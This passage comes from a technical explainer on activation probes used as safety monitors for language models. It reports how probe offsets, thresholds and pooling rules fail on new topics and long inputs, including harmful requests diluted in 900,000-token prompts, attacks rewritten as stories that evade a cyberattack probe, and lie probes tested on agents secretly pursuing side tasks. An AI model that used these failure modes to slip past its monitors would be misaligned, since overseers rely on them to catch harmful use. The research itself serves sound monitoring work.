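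Changing only the text prompt can also move a probe's score. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests to models that take both an image and a text. They then froze the probes and either replaced the text of each request with neutral filler of the same length or swapped texts between examples. The scores moved by between 0.26 and 1.86 standard deviations, and between 6% and 32% of the predictions flipped. The new text should have made little difference, because the image alone largely determines the label on the public benchmarks they used.

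Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on activations from inputs without the original request. In 15 of 16 configurations, these probes ranked the examples at least as well as probes whose inputs included it, so the flips came from a shift in the activations rather than a loss of useful information.

### Wrong offset or wrong direction

The formula for the score has two terms, and each can go wrong on a new topic.

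If w·μ + b is no longer near zero, the offset b is wrong and every score shifts by the same amount in the same direction. Once that shift is larger than w·t, the probe misclassifies even a typical statement of one class. The ranking of the scores doesn't change.

If w·t is close to zero, the activations for true and false statements still differ, but along a vector nearly at right angles to w, so the probe can't rank them. If w·t is negative, the ranking reverses, which can happen when truth probes are applied to negated statements.

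The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with class means of ±1, a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 2, shows what each failure does to the usual measures:

| Case | Mean of true and false statements along u | AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training topic | 1 and −1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Offset wrong | 4 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
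| Direction wrong | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Accuracy at the old threshold is almost the same in the last three rows, so you can't use it to tell which failure has occurred, but confidence differs. With the wrong offset, the probe gives a typical false statement a logit of 4, which is a 0.98 probability of being true. With the wrong direction alone, typical logits are near zero, so the probe is less confident.

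The AUROC values follow from a formula in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. If the scores of each class are Gaussian, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the two class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The offset b doesn't appear in it. The same paper offers a way to measure how wrong a direction is. It takes the probe w and a second probe v trained on the new data, and computes a cosine between them that weights each direction by how much the new activations vary along it:

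wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Across 24 datasets and three language models, it predicted the old probe's AUROC almost linearly, with an R² above 0.93 in every condition. A plain cosine treats all directions alike, including those along which the new activations hardly vary. Neither cosine depends on b, so a perfect value of 1 is compatible with a badly wrong offset.

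Both failures occur in real truth probes. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on all but one topic and tested it on the topic they had left out. When that topic was cities, it misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia." Yet the AUROC was 1.0, because every true statement scored higher than every false one. The cut-off was just too low. The other failure occurred on statements about where inventors lived, where no cut-off would have separated true from false accurately.

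Bürger and colleagues found the same contrast between two classifiers on a harder test. The language model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and gave 104 responses that were clearly either honest or lies. Their own method estimates t from activations with each topic's mean subtracted, then fits an offset. It ranked the responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, and nearly all of its roughly eight errors were lies that it classified as truthful. Logistic regression had an AUROC of only about 0.86 and made about 22 errors, misclassifying both lies and honest responses. Bürger and colleagues suspect that fitting w and b together makes the direction generalise worse, while fitting them separately makes a good offset harder to find. They tested this explanation only by comparing these two methods, which also differ in other ways.

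Part of the offset error may be predictable. Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different offsets, so one method also estimates a direction that distinguishes the two types and adjusts the offset based on an activation's position along it. This needs no labels from the new topic, but it corrects only for a difference that someone has already identified and included in the training data.

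### A ranking that transfers and a threshold that doesn't

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured ranking and calibration separately across 20 domains of regulation and company policy, including data protection and health privacy. For each domain, they built a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to distinguish compliant cases from violations. They used separate parts of the domain's data to choose the layer, set the threshold and test the probe. They then applied each probe to the other 19 domains, which gives 380 ordered pairs of domains.

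| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 (never below 0.79) |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 (95th percentile 0.40) |
| False positive rate of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7% (95th percentile 26–31%) |
| Accuracy with the threshold midway between the classes | 0.903 | 0.880 (about 0.56 in the worst cases) |

The ranking barely changed, but the calibration error rose almost sevenfold. The second row uses the Platt scaling described in the previous section, which worked very well in the domain its labels came from. The scaling's offset, like the probe's, was fitted to one domain's scores.

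The averages make the threshold look safer than it is. In the median pair, a threshold meant to flag 5% of compliant cases flagged 7%, which many users could accept. In the worst 5% of pairs, it flagged more than 25% of compliant cases. Someone who tested a threshold in only two or three new domains could easily miss these pairs.

The direction transferred so well because it is nearly the same in all 20 domains. A single probe trained on the pooled data had an AUROC of 0.953, about the same as the separate probes. Sadhu and colleagues also found that deleting the text of the regulation from every case left the AUROC unchanged, and concluded that the probes detect a general impression of wrongdoing instead of checking the case against the rule. So the experiment is good evidence about what happens to an offset when the direction stays right, but it doesn't show that such a probe can judge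 compliance.

The offset failed much more severely in a test by Ben-Ami and colleagues. Their probe estimates whether a video-language model has already seen the evidence, meaning the part of a video that answers a question. They trained it with logistic regression on 3,059 clips from one benchmark, 69% of which contained the evidence, and applied it unchanged to 3,913 clips from another benchmark, 13% of which did. The AUROC on the new clips was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on the new benchmark. But the average probability was 0.94, the ECE was 0.81, and the probe classified 99% of the clips as containing the evidence. Accuracy was 0.14 at the old threshold and 0.87 at one chosen on the new data.

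Logistic regression with an unpenalised offset gives an average probability on its training set equal to the share of positives, here about 0.69. The new benchmark has far fewer positive clips, which would have lowered the average if the clips in each class had kept their usual scores. Instead, the average rose to 0.94, so the activations must have moved along w.

A new threshold stopped the probe from answering "yes" to everything, but the improvement in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.87 doesn't show that the probe is useful. Since 87% of the new clips lack the evidence, answering "no" every time would also score 0.87, and even the best possible threshold did no better. With such unequal class sizes, the probe's ranking can show whether it is useful, but its accuracy can't. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore used the probe to choose the best moment in a video to answer, which requires comparing scores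 but no threshold.

### Resetting the threshold

When only the offset is wrong, correcting the probe means fitting just one or two numbers, and w stays the same. Adding a constant to b shifts every logit by that constant, which for a yes-or-no decision is equivalent to moving the threshold the other way. If the scores also need to be read as probabilities, b itself has to change, and perhaps the slope too. The hard part is getting suitable data from the new setting.

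The labels required depend on what the threshold is for. Limiting the false positive rate to 5% requires only negative examples from the new setting, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of their scores. Zhang and colleagues did this after moving probes between two image-safety benchmarks. In one direction of transfer, the old thresholds had flagged between 55% and 80% of the harmless examples. The new ones flagged between 4% and 5% in all 16 configurations. This result was almost guaranteed, because they tested the thresholds on the same examples they had used to set them. In a fairer test within each benchmark, they set the threshold on 264 to 343 harmless examples and tested it on different ones. A target of 5% then gave actual rates between 2.2% and 6.7%. Stricter targets need more data, because with 100 negative examples, a 1% threshold depends on only the highest one or two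 scores.

Minimising errors or calibrating the probabilities also requires positive examples, in about the proportion in which they will occur. Ben-Ami and colleagues tried this with labelled clips from only eight videos of the new benchmark. Refitting the offset by Platt scaling, with the slope held fixed, raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.865. Another common method, choosing the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, reached only 0.70 on the same labels because it ignores how common each class is. In five other settings where the classes were balanced, the old threshold already gave an accuracy within 0.01 of the best, and refitting it on eight videos made things slightly worse. It therefore helps to know the share of positives in advance, but a developer may not have that information.

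Subtracting the average score in the new setting removes any shift shared by all the inputs without needing labels, and Bürger and colleagues use topic means in this way. This method assumes that the classes are balanced. In the one-dimensional example with means of ±1, if only 13% of the inputs are positive, the average position is −0.74. A threshold there would classify about 40% of the negatives as positive, while the threshold with the fewest errors is at 0.95. If each input has a matched control from the same context, subtracting the control's score avoids this problem, but such controls aren't always available.

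Ben-Ami and colleagues explain why two standard label-free corrections also fail. One estimates the new share of positives from how many inputs the probe classifies as positive at its old threshold, which is useless when the probe classifies 99% of them as positive. The other, temperature scaling, can't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5.

Resetting the cut-off once may not be enough for a system whose inputs vary. The medical experiments presented the same facts as textbook prose, patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. For one language model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across these styles, so no single cut-off would be close to the best for all four.

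### When the ranking has failed too

Changing b moves all scores together without changing their order, so it can't restore a lost ranking. When Zhang and colleagues transferred probes between benchmarks, the AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the new benchmark. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, the transferred probes detected between 6% and 14% of the unsafe examples. Choosing the threshold using the test labels raised this only to between 7% and 15%, while the probes trained on the new benchmark detected between 34% and 89%. Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probes also reach this limit. Their direction transferred well between areas of regulation, but directions trained only on compliance data had AUROCs of about 0.5 on general safety data, and vice versa.

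However, AUROC can fall even when the direction is still right for each topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-means probes on five language models, and the probes separated harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. With their original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

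This looks like more than a wrong offset, because new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on others still gave an average error of 23% to 33% across the two classes. The AUROC over all 70 pairs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time.

A probe can rank better within pairs than overall if each topic has its own offset. A harmless question about malware may score above a harmful question about tax fraud, even though the probe scores the harmful question higher within each topic. In the earlier formula, w·t is still positive for most topics, but w·μ + b differs between topics, and a single b can't be right for all of them. So when a new setting mixes many topics, a poor overall ranking may be partly due to these offsets. Separate thresholds for each topic could fix that part, but they would require knowing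 the topic of each request and having labeled examples from that topic.

The alternative is to fit w again. Schwarz trained new probes on labelled pairs for three of the models, and these recovered the distinction. The activations had contained the information, but along directions that were not needed to fit the original training data. Refitting w takes far more labels than resetting b because it estimates thousands of numbers instead of one. The new direction is also fitted to a particular set of examples, as the old one was.

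## What hidden layers and pooling over tokens change

A linear probe's logit changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't level off beyond the training data. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network whose logit can change at different rates for different inputs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a truth classifier of this type with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and applies the ReLU function, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer combines the last 64 values into one logit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability.

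The bends in the score can let confidence fall on unfamiliar activations. But ordinary training doesn't optimize for this, and far enough from the training data the score becomes a straight line again.

### Two hidden units by hand

Recall the alternative rule from the one-dimensional example with class means of ±1, in which the logit follows 2x up to x = 5 and then falls back to zero at x = 10. A network with two hidden units can follow that rule:

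h₁ = max(0, x + 5), h₂ = max(0, x − 5), logit = 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 10.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | −20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 55 | 45 | −80 | practically 0 |

Between −5 and 5, only h₁ is above zero, and the logit is 2(x + 5) − 10 = 2x, the same as the linear probe's. Above 5, both units are on and the logit is 20 − 2x. It reaches zero at x = 10, as intended, but keeps falling. At x = 20, the network gives the negative label a probability of almost 1, although x is far on the positive side. Below −5, both units are off, so the logit stays at −10 and the confidence at 0.99995 however far x moves.

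A third unit, 2·max(0, x − 10), could flatten the right-hand side. It makes the logit zero from x = 10 onwards because the slopes 2, −4 and 2 cancel. But if training produced a last weight of 2.01 instead of 2, the logit would rise by 0.01 per unit of x and reach 10 at x = 1,010. There are no training examples that far out to correct the weight.

### Why every ray ends on a straight line

The same reasoning works for any number of units. If we fix which units are on and which are off, each "on" unit simply passes on its weighted sum and each "off" unit outputs zero. A network with two hidden layers then reduces to

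f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying this out gives Vx + a, where V and a stay the same until some unit switches. A function of this form, a linear map plus a constant, is affine.

The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier has 448 hidden units, so it has at most 2⁴⁴⁸ such regions, or about 7 × 10¹³⁴. A function that is affine in each of finitely many such regions is piecewise affine.

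Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove a general result. They start with a lemma about rays. When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

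In that last region, the network's outputs are αVx + a. Suppose the network has one output per class, and let v_k be the row of V that belongs to class k. The lead of class k over class l is then

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l).

If class k has the largest v_k·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, apart from constants that soon become negligible. The softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to several classes, gives class k a probability of 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, each term in the sum shrinks toward zero and the probability tends to 1.

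The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. If their rows differ, they tie only when x lies exactly on a flat surface with no volume, so the theorem holds for almost every x. If their rows are identical, they can tie throughout a region, so the theorem assumes that no region has identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

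For a probe with a single logit, the condition is that V is not zero. In the two-unit network, V is zero below −5, where both units are off. This is much less likely in a wide layer. If 256 units were each independently on or off with equal probability, the chance that all of them would be off is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The argument also holds for straight paths that start from a training example instead of the origin. Temperature scaling doesn't change the conclusion, because a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit when divided by the temperature T.

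### Multiplying noise until the network is sure

The theorem doesn't specify how large α has to be. Hein and colleagues measured this on image classifiers trained on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories). They generated images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor α that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The table gives the median over 10,000 trials, along with results for a training method called ACET.

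| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Confidence above 95% after clipping, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Confidence above 95% after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks already had a penalty on large weights, so the low factors were not due to a lack of regularisation. Multiplying an image usually pushes some pixel values above the allowed maximum, which makes the image invalid. The last two rows therefore show results after every pixel was clipped to the allowed range. The ordinary networks remained overconfident on nearly all of these clipped images, which are valid inputs.

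ACET builds on CEDA, a simpler method in which half of each training batch is noise and the loss penalises confidence on it. CEDA reduced confidence on similar noise to the lowest possible value, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the noise raised it to 0.985 on CIFAR-10. ACET therefore searches near each noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence and trains on that. This reduced confidence on the altered noise to 0.112, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes, and test error on real images hardly changed.

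ACET also raised the scaling factor on three of the four datasets. On MNIST, the new factor is too large to have practical meaning. On CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9, even though ACET had nearly eliminated confidence on unscaled noise. Training on noise flattens the score where the noise lies, but it does not necessarily make the slopes cancel further out.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, found the same problem with a more varied set of outliers. They multiplied noise images by 10,000 and counted how many passed a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. With ordinary networks, at least 99.4% of the scaled noise passed on all five datasets. With networks trained to give low confidence on 300,000 miscellaneous images, at least 99% still passed on four datasets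 and 57% on MNIST. Moving 10,000 units from a noise image in a random direction gave similar results.

### How far real activations travel

The theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but a language model produces only the activations that some text leads to, and a new topic or format moves them by a limited amount. At that distance, an activation may still be in a region where the network's logit falls. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a fixed range. Ordinary networks are often less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

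The theorem rules out a guarantee that an MLP probe's confidence will fall with distance, but it doesn't predict the confidence on a particular new dataset. An MLP probe is also harder to reason about than a linear one, because a displacement δ changes a linear probe's logit by w·δ for every input, while the change in a ReLU probe's logit depends on which regions the activation starts in and passes through.

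Some designs avoid the limit at infinity. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by ten doesn't change the result. A normalised activation with 4,096 entries always has a length of 64, so a linear probe with a slope of 2 can't produce a logit beyond about ±128, apart from the offset. A logit of 128 is still far into saturation, so the bound alone does little for calibration.

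### Multilayer truth classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and animals, then trained their classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for the language model OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B.

Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT-6.7B write sentences, and three people fact-checked the 245 factual ones. Of these, 48.6% were true, but the classifier labelled about 70% as true. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer, while its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.56 to 0.64. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, the threshold averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to between 0.65 and 0.71. Although the classifier had three hidden layers, it seems to have made the same offset error that linear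 probes make on new topics. Most of its scores were too high, and moving the threshold recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell also retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It reached a training accuracy of only 62.5%, compared with 86.4% on the real labels. Short training seems a more likely reason than the one they gave, which was that the classifier lacked the capacity to memorise the data. It trained for only five epochs, or passes through the data, which works as early stopping. Each training set had fewer than 5,500 statements and each activation had 4,096 entries, so by Cover's result even a linear classifier could probably have separated the shuffled labels. Longer training could have given both a better fit and steeper slopes.

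The same design fails on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B and trained it on affirmative statements. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements in a set of scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. They plotted calibration only for the affirmative facts, so their results don't show how confident the probes were on the negated ones.

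The training data seem to matter more here than the hidden layers. Bürger and colleagues got a linear classifier to work on negated statements about new topics by training it on both affirmative and negated statements. Only about 3% of Levinstein and Herrmann's training statements were negated.

More flexible probes can still rank unfamiliar inputs better than linear ones. *Telling FIBS* trained several types of probe on 153,000 examples of honest and false statements and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. On most of the larger language models, all the probe types had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, the linear probes reached 0.89, the MLP probes 0.94, and two designs that read many tokens and layers 0.98. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether the flexible probes were also better calibrated.

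The scores in that test came from a comparison that suits linear probes. The researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", scored the answers "Yes." and "No." separately, and took the difference. Any shift that the two versions share cancels exactly for a linear probe, since w·(x₁ + δ) − w·(x₂ + δ) = w·(x₁ − x₂). In a ReLU probe, the shift cancels exactly only if both activations lie in the same linear region.

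### From one token to a long text

So far the probe has scored one activation per text, usually from the last token. A monitor for long conversations often scores every token and then combines, or pools, the scores. The pooling rule can change the result as much as the probe's weights do.

Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a logit of −4. The table shows two texts. One has 1,000 tokens, including one strange token with a logit of 128. The other has 900,000 tokens, including a harmful request of 200 tokens that each have a logit of 3.

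| Pooling rule | One strange token in 1,000 | Harmful request in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −3.87 | −3.998 |
| Maximum | 128 | 3 |
| Highest mean over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 9.2 | 3 |

Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of the strange token, but it dilutes the harmful request just as much. The probe gives the long text a probability of about 0.02 of being harmful, so it is confidently wrong even though it scored every token of the request correctly. For a linear probe, averaging the logits is the same as scoring the average activation, and the long text's average activation looks harmless.

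When a probe's output is the maximum logit over all tokens, a single token can make it positive, and a longer text is more likely to contain such a token. Suppose the logits of harmless tokens vary around −4 with a standard deviation of 1. About 1 in 32,000 would then be positive. If the tokens were independent, a harmless text of 100 tokens would have a 0.3% chance of containing a positive one, and a text of 900,000 tokens would contain about 28. The maximum would almost certainly be positive in the long text, even though its logits follow the same distribution as those in the short one.

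Averaging over short windows first is a compromise, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes it among its probe designs. Ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel within a window, while a request longer than the window keeps its full score. An extreme enough token still produces a high score, as the 9.2 in the table shows.

Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. For each token with activation y, the probe computes a relevance q·y and a value v·y, where q and v are learned. It then averages the values, weighting each by e^(q·y) divided by the sum of these terms over all tokens. This average always lies between the lowest and highest value in the text.

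These weights also depend on the length of the text. If one token's relevance is 10 higher than every other token's, its weight is about 22,000 times each of theirs. That gives it 96% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a text of 900,000. If its value is 8 and the others' is −4, the logit is about 7.5 for the shorter text and −3.7 for the longer one.

An attention probe is not piecewise affine, because its attention weights involve an exponential, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. It still tends to saturate when all the activations grow in proportion, because the weight concentrates on the token with the highest relevance and that token's value keeps growing.

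The best pooling rule for ranking texts depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, their test replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word. Last-token probes did best because averaging over the template diluted the difference. For detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread out, probes that read every token did better. But moving from short synthetic prompts to real conversations lowered the AUROC by 0.20 to 0.28 under every pooling rule. Learned attention also needs enough examples of both classes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that it did worse than mean pooling when the classes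 were unbalanced.

### What Google's tests found on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules in their work on cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained nearly all their probes on short prompts and chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then applied the probes to prompts padded with code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
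|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

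(A head is one set of learned weights, and the probe adds up the results of all its heads.)

The first two rows use the same training method but pool the scores differently, and so do the third and fourth. In both pairs, replacing an average with a maximum turned a probe that missed most long attacks into one that missed almost none but flagged many more harmless prompts. Performance on short attacks changed little, so a test on short prompts would have shown almost no sign of either failure.

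Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that applies attention within windows of ten tokens and then takes the maximum over the windows. A variant that used a plain maximum at run time had a slightly lower overall error, but its results varied much more between training runs. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the training resources. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection, so solving the length problem did not make it robust to other shifts.

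Random starting weights matter more for these probes than for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which has a single best solution. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. On average, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 relative to a typical run. The choice of design mattered more. Typical runs of the best design had an error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe.

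Part of that gap may come from how they trained the linear probe. On 12 other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. But those settings can't explain the 99% miss rate on long attacks, because the linear probe with a moving average was trained the same way and missed fewer than 2%.

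## When unfamiliar inputs lower confidence instead

The ReLU theorem describes inputs scaled up without limit, but confidence often falls on the unfamiliar inputs that networks meet in practice. The strongest evidence for this is in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023). Across eight datasets, a network's predictions tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input.

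If probes behaved the same way, they would become less confident on unfamiliar activations without anyone designing them to. Whether we should expect this depends on what causes the effect.

### The best guess without looking

Kang and colleagues define this guess as the output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network must give the same output for every input. For a classifier trained with the logistic loss or its multiclass version, the guess is each class's share of the training labels. With two equally common classes, this is a probability of 0.5 for each. If 99% of the training examples are negative, it is a confidence of 0.99 in "negative", so moving towards this guess makes a classifier cautious only if its training classes are reasonably balanced.

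They mostly trained image networks and tested them on shifted versions of their data, such as blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second, simpler classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs. The unfamiliarity score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant with three loss functions.

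Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with a variance. On more unfamiliar inputs, the predicted variance grew towards its best constant value, which is large. They use this result to argue against a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs lower a classifier's confidence just by producing smaller outputs.

The evidence is weaker for text. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced much of the effect. The researchers also acknowledge that the unfamiliarity score would rate a narrow subset of the training data as highly unfamiliar, because it is easy to distinguish from the whole, even if the network handles it well.

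### Features that shrink on the way through

Each of the later layers multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a bias that doesn't depend on the input. The proposed explanation is that training makes these matrices respond mainly to a small set of directions, and that the features of familiar inputs lie largely along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the multiplication shrinks those features more.

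These losses compound across layers. If familiar features keep 80% of their length at each layer and unfamiliar ones keep 40%, then after four layers 41% of the familiar signal remains but only 2.6% of the unfamiliar signal. The biases then largely determine the output for unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the weighted features shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of their length lay along the main directions of the weights. They also calculated the network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases, and found that it closely matched the best constant guess. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) similarly reports that, in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the features of house-number photographs are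 closer to the origin than those of familiar images.

They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks without biases. Training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction, and if an input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the network's output is small. If the last layer has a bias, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the best guess only if those examples have roughly the same class balance as the full training set.

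In one exception, predictions moved away from the constant when Kang and colleagues altered digits with an adversarial attack, which deliberately changes pixels to mislead the network. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals at every layer, probably because the attack searches for changes that the weights respond to.

The second exception involved no attacker. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they contained impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. The noise enlarged the network's internal features and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This case matters more for probes, because an unfamiliar text could also contain, by chance, something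 that the probe's weights respond to strongly.

### How both results can be true

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the output by α. Suppose a familiar image has a logit of 8 and an unfamiliar image of the same size has a logit of 0.2. The network gives the unfamiliar image a probability of only 0.55, as Kang and colleagues would predict. Multiplying every pixel of that image by 50 raises the logit to 10 and the probability to 0.99995, consistent with the ReLU theorem.

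The theorem describes what happens along a ray, while the experiments show where typical unfamiliar inputs land in feature space. The proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of bounded length, which rules out the scaling that the theorem relies on.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that each result holds in its own setting, but some of their reasons don't explain low confidence. They point out that a softmax output can't diverge, because probabilities can't exceed 1. But a probability just below 1 is still highly confident, and Hein and colleagues' networks had softmax outputs too. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues also mention normalisation layers, which keep activations bounded, but these don't seem necessary for the effect, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

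### Why a probe may not inherit the effect

In those experiments, the researchers measured confidence on the same task they had trained the layers to perform. A probe, by contrast, is a single layer on top of frozen activations from a language model trained to predict text. Nothing in that training makes the activation of an unfamiliar text shrink along the probe's weight vector w.

Part of the mechanism still applies, because a shift at right angles to w doesn't change the logit or the probe's confidence. The probe becomes less confident only if the activation moves towards the decision boundary.

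An activation can move away from the boundary as it shrinks towards zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that activations from random pairs of tokens tend to point in similar directions, so their mean can lie far from zero. Suppose the mean of the training activations is 5 units from zero along the probe direction, the boundary passes through this mean, and the slope is 2. The offset b must be −10. An activation that shrinks to zero then has a logit of −10, so the probe gives the negative label a confidence of 0.99995.

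It is also unclear whether unfamiliar text makes a language model's activations shorter. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) compared two groups of prompts whose context contradicted what Llama models had learned, and found no significant difference in activation length between the groups. The comparison is narrow, but it shows that length doesn't reflect every change in how a model handles its input. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that activations become sparser on harder inputs, meaning that most of their magnitude is in fewer entries. A sparser activation can be just as long and produce a higher logit. For example, the vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have length 5, but a probe with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and no offset gives the first a logit twice as high.

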